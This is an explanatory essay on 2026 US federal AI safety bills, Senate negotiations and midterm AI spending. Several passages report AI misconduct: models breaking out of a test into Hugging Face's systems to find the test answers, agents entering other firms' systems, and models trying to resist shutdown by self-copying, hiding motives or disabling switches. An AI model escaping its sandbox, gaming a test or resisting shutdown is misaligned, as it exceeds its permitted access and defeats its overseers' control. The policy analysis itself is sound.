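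The sponsors rewrote the frontier-model part and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
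- A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, and pay for a yearly audit.
- A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also let a licensed organization judge, at any time, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

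The FRONTIER Act's second level would cover companies that spend a billion dollars on training but sell little, which SB 53 mostly does not cover. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation in total. The act would also require independent audits, which California's sponsors dropped from SB 53.

It would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict access by suspending a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bullock did not list this power among the catastrophic-risk provisions in the June draft. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The company could demand a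 hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

These rules closely match the complaints about the June order, which came by letter with no published basis, end date or hearing. The sponsors don't mention that order in their summary, so the connection is an inference, but it is hard to see why else they would have made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

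The proposed power might have changed the Fable 5 case considerably. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's main defense in June was that other public models could do the same things. Under this bill, that defense would have had legal force, and Commerce would have had to answer it with evidence. But the bill rules out the use of other powers only when the stated ground is imminent catastrophe. Officials who preferred export controls could presumably say that they were protecting an American technological lead, and send a letter as before.

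The narrower preemption won over some earlier opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, had objected to the June draft but now backed the bill because states would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing, according to Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the first version but praised the new one, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less favorable in its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

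### The kill switch bill

Also on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites two incidents as the reason. One was the June episode, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The other became public on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*.

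The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to cut off any user, suspend a system or shut it down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from slowing a system to switching it off. A company that disobeyed would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

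The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiry date for an order. It does require a report to Congress explaining each one.

Lieu and Moran said the bill dealt with the problems behind both incidents, but its definitions make this doubtful. It covers only incidents that have already happened, in which a system causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, resists shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal nobody gave it. By Anthropic's account, officials in June had only learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. No covered incident had happened, so the department could not have used this power.

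The Hugging Face break-in fits better but not perfectly, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models. A government lawyer would argue that the red-teaming exclusion requires a controlled environment, which the models had left. An OpenAI lawyer would point to the words "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The sponsors could fix the ambiguity with a sentence.

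Critics raised practical doubts about the bill. Semafor noted that capable models can resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) described businesses' worry that a model they depend on could become unavailable overnight, as had happened to Anthropic's customers. The bill partly addresses this by having the department consider moving customers to an older version or a backup.

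Supporters of the bill included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI. The sponsors cited the AI Policy Institute's finding that 86% of voters want a guaranteed off switch. The pollster asked about the technical ability to shut a model down, but not about who should be allowed to do it, which is the harder question in the bill. In August, after more companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not done so by early December.

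### The Senate draft

The most powerful sponsors were in the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it as early as mid-September. The senators never published a text, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes the terms that congressional aides and a lobbyist described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

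California lost both the duty of care and the power to stop a release with SB 1047, and New York gave up its own ban on releasing dangerous models in 2025. The return of these provisions in a draft negotiated by the Republican majority leader is a remarkable change in fifteen months, given that Cruz spent the first half of 2025 trying to stop states from passing much weaker rules. The senators may have been discussing a softer version than the first reports suggested. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were debating whether the Commerce Secretary should be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, which is a milder power than blocking a release.

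The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Polls gave the senators little guidance, because voters preferred government to companies but preferred independent experts to government when polls offered that option. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, a day after Gold had reported momentum.

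Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged by September 16 that Congress's chance to act before the election was essentially gone. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that without agreement between the parties, any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He had already canceled one committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also attributes the lack of consensus to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

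### Anthropic's draft and a proposed ban

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates found the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

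Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can shut off a model before the company gets a hearing, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep the model on while the government makes its case. Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer its version, having lost its best product for nineteen days. It also has a respectable argument, since American courts usually want evidence before the government stops a business from selling something. The counterargument is that a court may need weeks to decide, while a model that helps people attack hospitals can do damage within hours.

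The draft is consistent with Anthropic's June request for a fair statutory process. Safety groups also objected to a clause overriding some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its retreat, like Trahan and Obernolte's in July, suggests that the 2025 preemption fight had made safety groups wary of any such wording, even from a company they often agree with.

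The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act goes further than the other bills. As its title indicates, it aims to prohibit AI that greatly surpasses human abilities, while the others would let companies keep building more powerful models under supervision. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but few preferred a ban to guardrails. The FRONTIER Act offers something close to those guardrails.

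None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, a month before this Congress was due to end. Their content shows a clearer trend than their chances of passing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study that ended in June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed and that modest ones matching what companies already did had become law. The federal drafts of the next three months moved toward stricter rules, and each would have given the government some power to stop a model.

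### The midterm elections

Both sides of the dispute used super PACs to try to influence who would sit in the next Congress. These committees can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025 with about $100 million, wanted light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. Its largest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that a tracker counted $79 million in AI spending across 68 House and Senate seats.

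More than a quarter of that money went to one House primary. In New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June. The industry evidently meant its campaign against him as a warning to anyone who regulates AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of the industry's super PACs as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

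The result is poor evidence that voters dislike regulation, though. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores's side outspent the industry by nearly two to one. One can safely conclude only that $23 million in spending did not make the race a choice between opposing views on AI policy. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is probably right but cannot have been Leading the Future's aim.

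After the primaries the industry became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described super PACs changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of campaign-finance records, the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had also moved over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group said broke disclosure rules. Most of its general-election money went to safe seats, where a donor can win the goodwill of elected officials without affecting the result, so the networks' overall win rates are a poor measure of public opinion.

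The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. The result was striking for a Republican state, but Democrats did well across the country in 2026 and won both chambers of Congress. Fortune counted the closest races and found that most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First had supported because they favored stronger safeguards. Candidates' party seems to have mattered far more than their position on AI.

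Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results are better evidence of public feeling than any poll, because the ballot questions carried no party labels and rejecting a data center has real costs, such as lost tax revenue. But the votes reflect concerns about electricity bills, land and water as much as about AI. The AI Policy Institute's survey found that some people who oppose a data center would accept one with safety rules attached. A voter could also reject a data center and still be angry if the government cut off access to the chatbot that runs in it.

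There is no good evidence that limits on AI models decided a federal race. Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Voters had ranked it last of 13 issues in the September survey for Bores's new organization. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI spending in politics was clearly not working. If legislators agree with him, they may have less reason to fear sponsoring a strict bill than they did after Bores's defeat in June.

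### What moved Congress

In June 2025 Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI at all. By September 2026 three senior senators were discussing a federal power to block models. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported a broader willingness to regulate, but no quick path to a law. The people involved cited different events from the intervening months as their reasons.

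| Event | Who linked it to a bill | Reason to doubt that it was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos, April | Trahan, for the June draft | The June draft contained no listed power to stop a model |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Lieu and Moran, for the kill switch bill | Trahan and Obernolte had already published their draft |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, July 21 | Lieu and Moran, and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act | The kill switch text is older |
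| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, September | People close to the Senate talks | Cruz had scheduled a committee session before August |

The published text of the kill switch bill is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* says that Hugging Face itself had reported the breach a week before OpenAI did, so around July 14. Lieu was therefore drafting a shutdown power before the public knew of the break-in. The June order, or the worries about Mythos that led to it, better explains why the bill existed, though the break-in explains much better why it got attention.

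The FRONTIER Act is harder to date in this way, because its sponsors were still revising the text on July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement. One of them, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used the break-out to argue for the bill in a statement from Lori Trahan's office, saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the section on provisional orders, hearings and burdens of proof is unlikely to have been written in a day. It deals with how the government should stop a model, a question raised by the events of June, whereas the break-in raised the question of whether anyone could stop one.

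Coxon's resignation has the weakest support as a cause, although the testimony for it is the most direct. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left over fears that AI could get out of control. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Semafor's sources as saying that his departure largely motivated the Senate bill. Anonymous negotiators often prefer to credit one brave person rather than months of staff work. The resignation may well have brought the three senators together that month, but it followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had entered other companies' systems. Without those incidents, Congress would probably have ignored Coxon's warning, as it had many earlier ones.

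On this evidence, the June order probably helped the cause of a federal safety law, mostly by shaping what the bills contain. Supporters of regulation in both parties treated it as proof that the government would restrict models anyway, and argued that it should do so under rules. Bullock made this argument within weeks and wrote that people across the political spectrum agreed with him. EPIC grew out of the fight over the Clipper chip, but no similar organization appears to have formed in June to resist AI restrictions. The industry's main political network was already ten months old and had grown out of the fights over state laws.

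The order could still have reduced support for a bill in ways that these sources would not record. Because the bill was never introduced, senators who disliked the order had no need to say that it had put them off. The disputes that surfaced in September were about testing models and how far a bill should go, and a senator worried about another secret shutdown might have expressed that worry in the same terms.

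Polls can't show whether the order changed support for AI safety rules, because pollsters seldom repeated a question word for word over the summer. The closest comparison uses two different questions. On June 10 and 11, just before the order, 71% of likely voters supported a bill requiring safety tests and 13% opposed it. In late September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and 9% did not. Among people who took a side, support was 85% in June and 91% in September. The samples and wording differ too much to treat the 6-point difference as a rise, but the results make a collapse in support unlikely. Even a real rise would not show that the order had increased support, since by September people had also heard about a summer of break-ins.

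The strongest reason to think the order made a law less likely is the prospect of a presidential veto, not voters' opinions. In June the Trump administration found that it could stop a model within hours, by letter, without publishing its evidence, and could get a second company to limit a launch by asking. The FRONTIER Act would give officials a clearer power but take away much of that freedom by setting time limits, requiring written findings and letting a judge review them. An administration that already has what it wants from export law has little to gain from the act. The same limits may make the new Democratic majorities in Congress want the act more.
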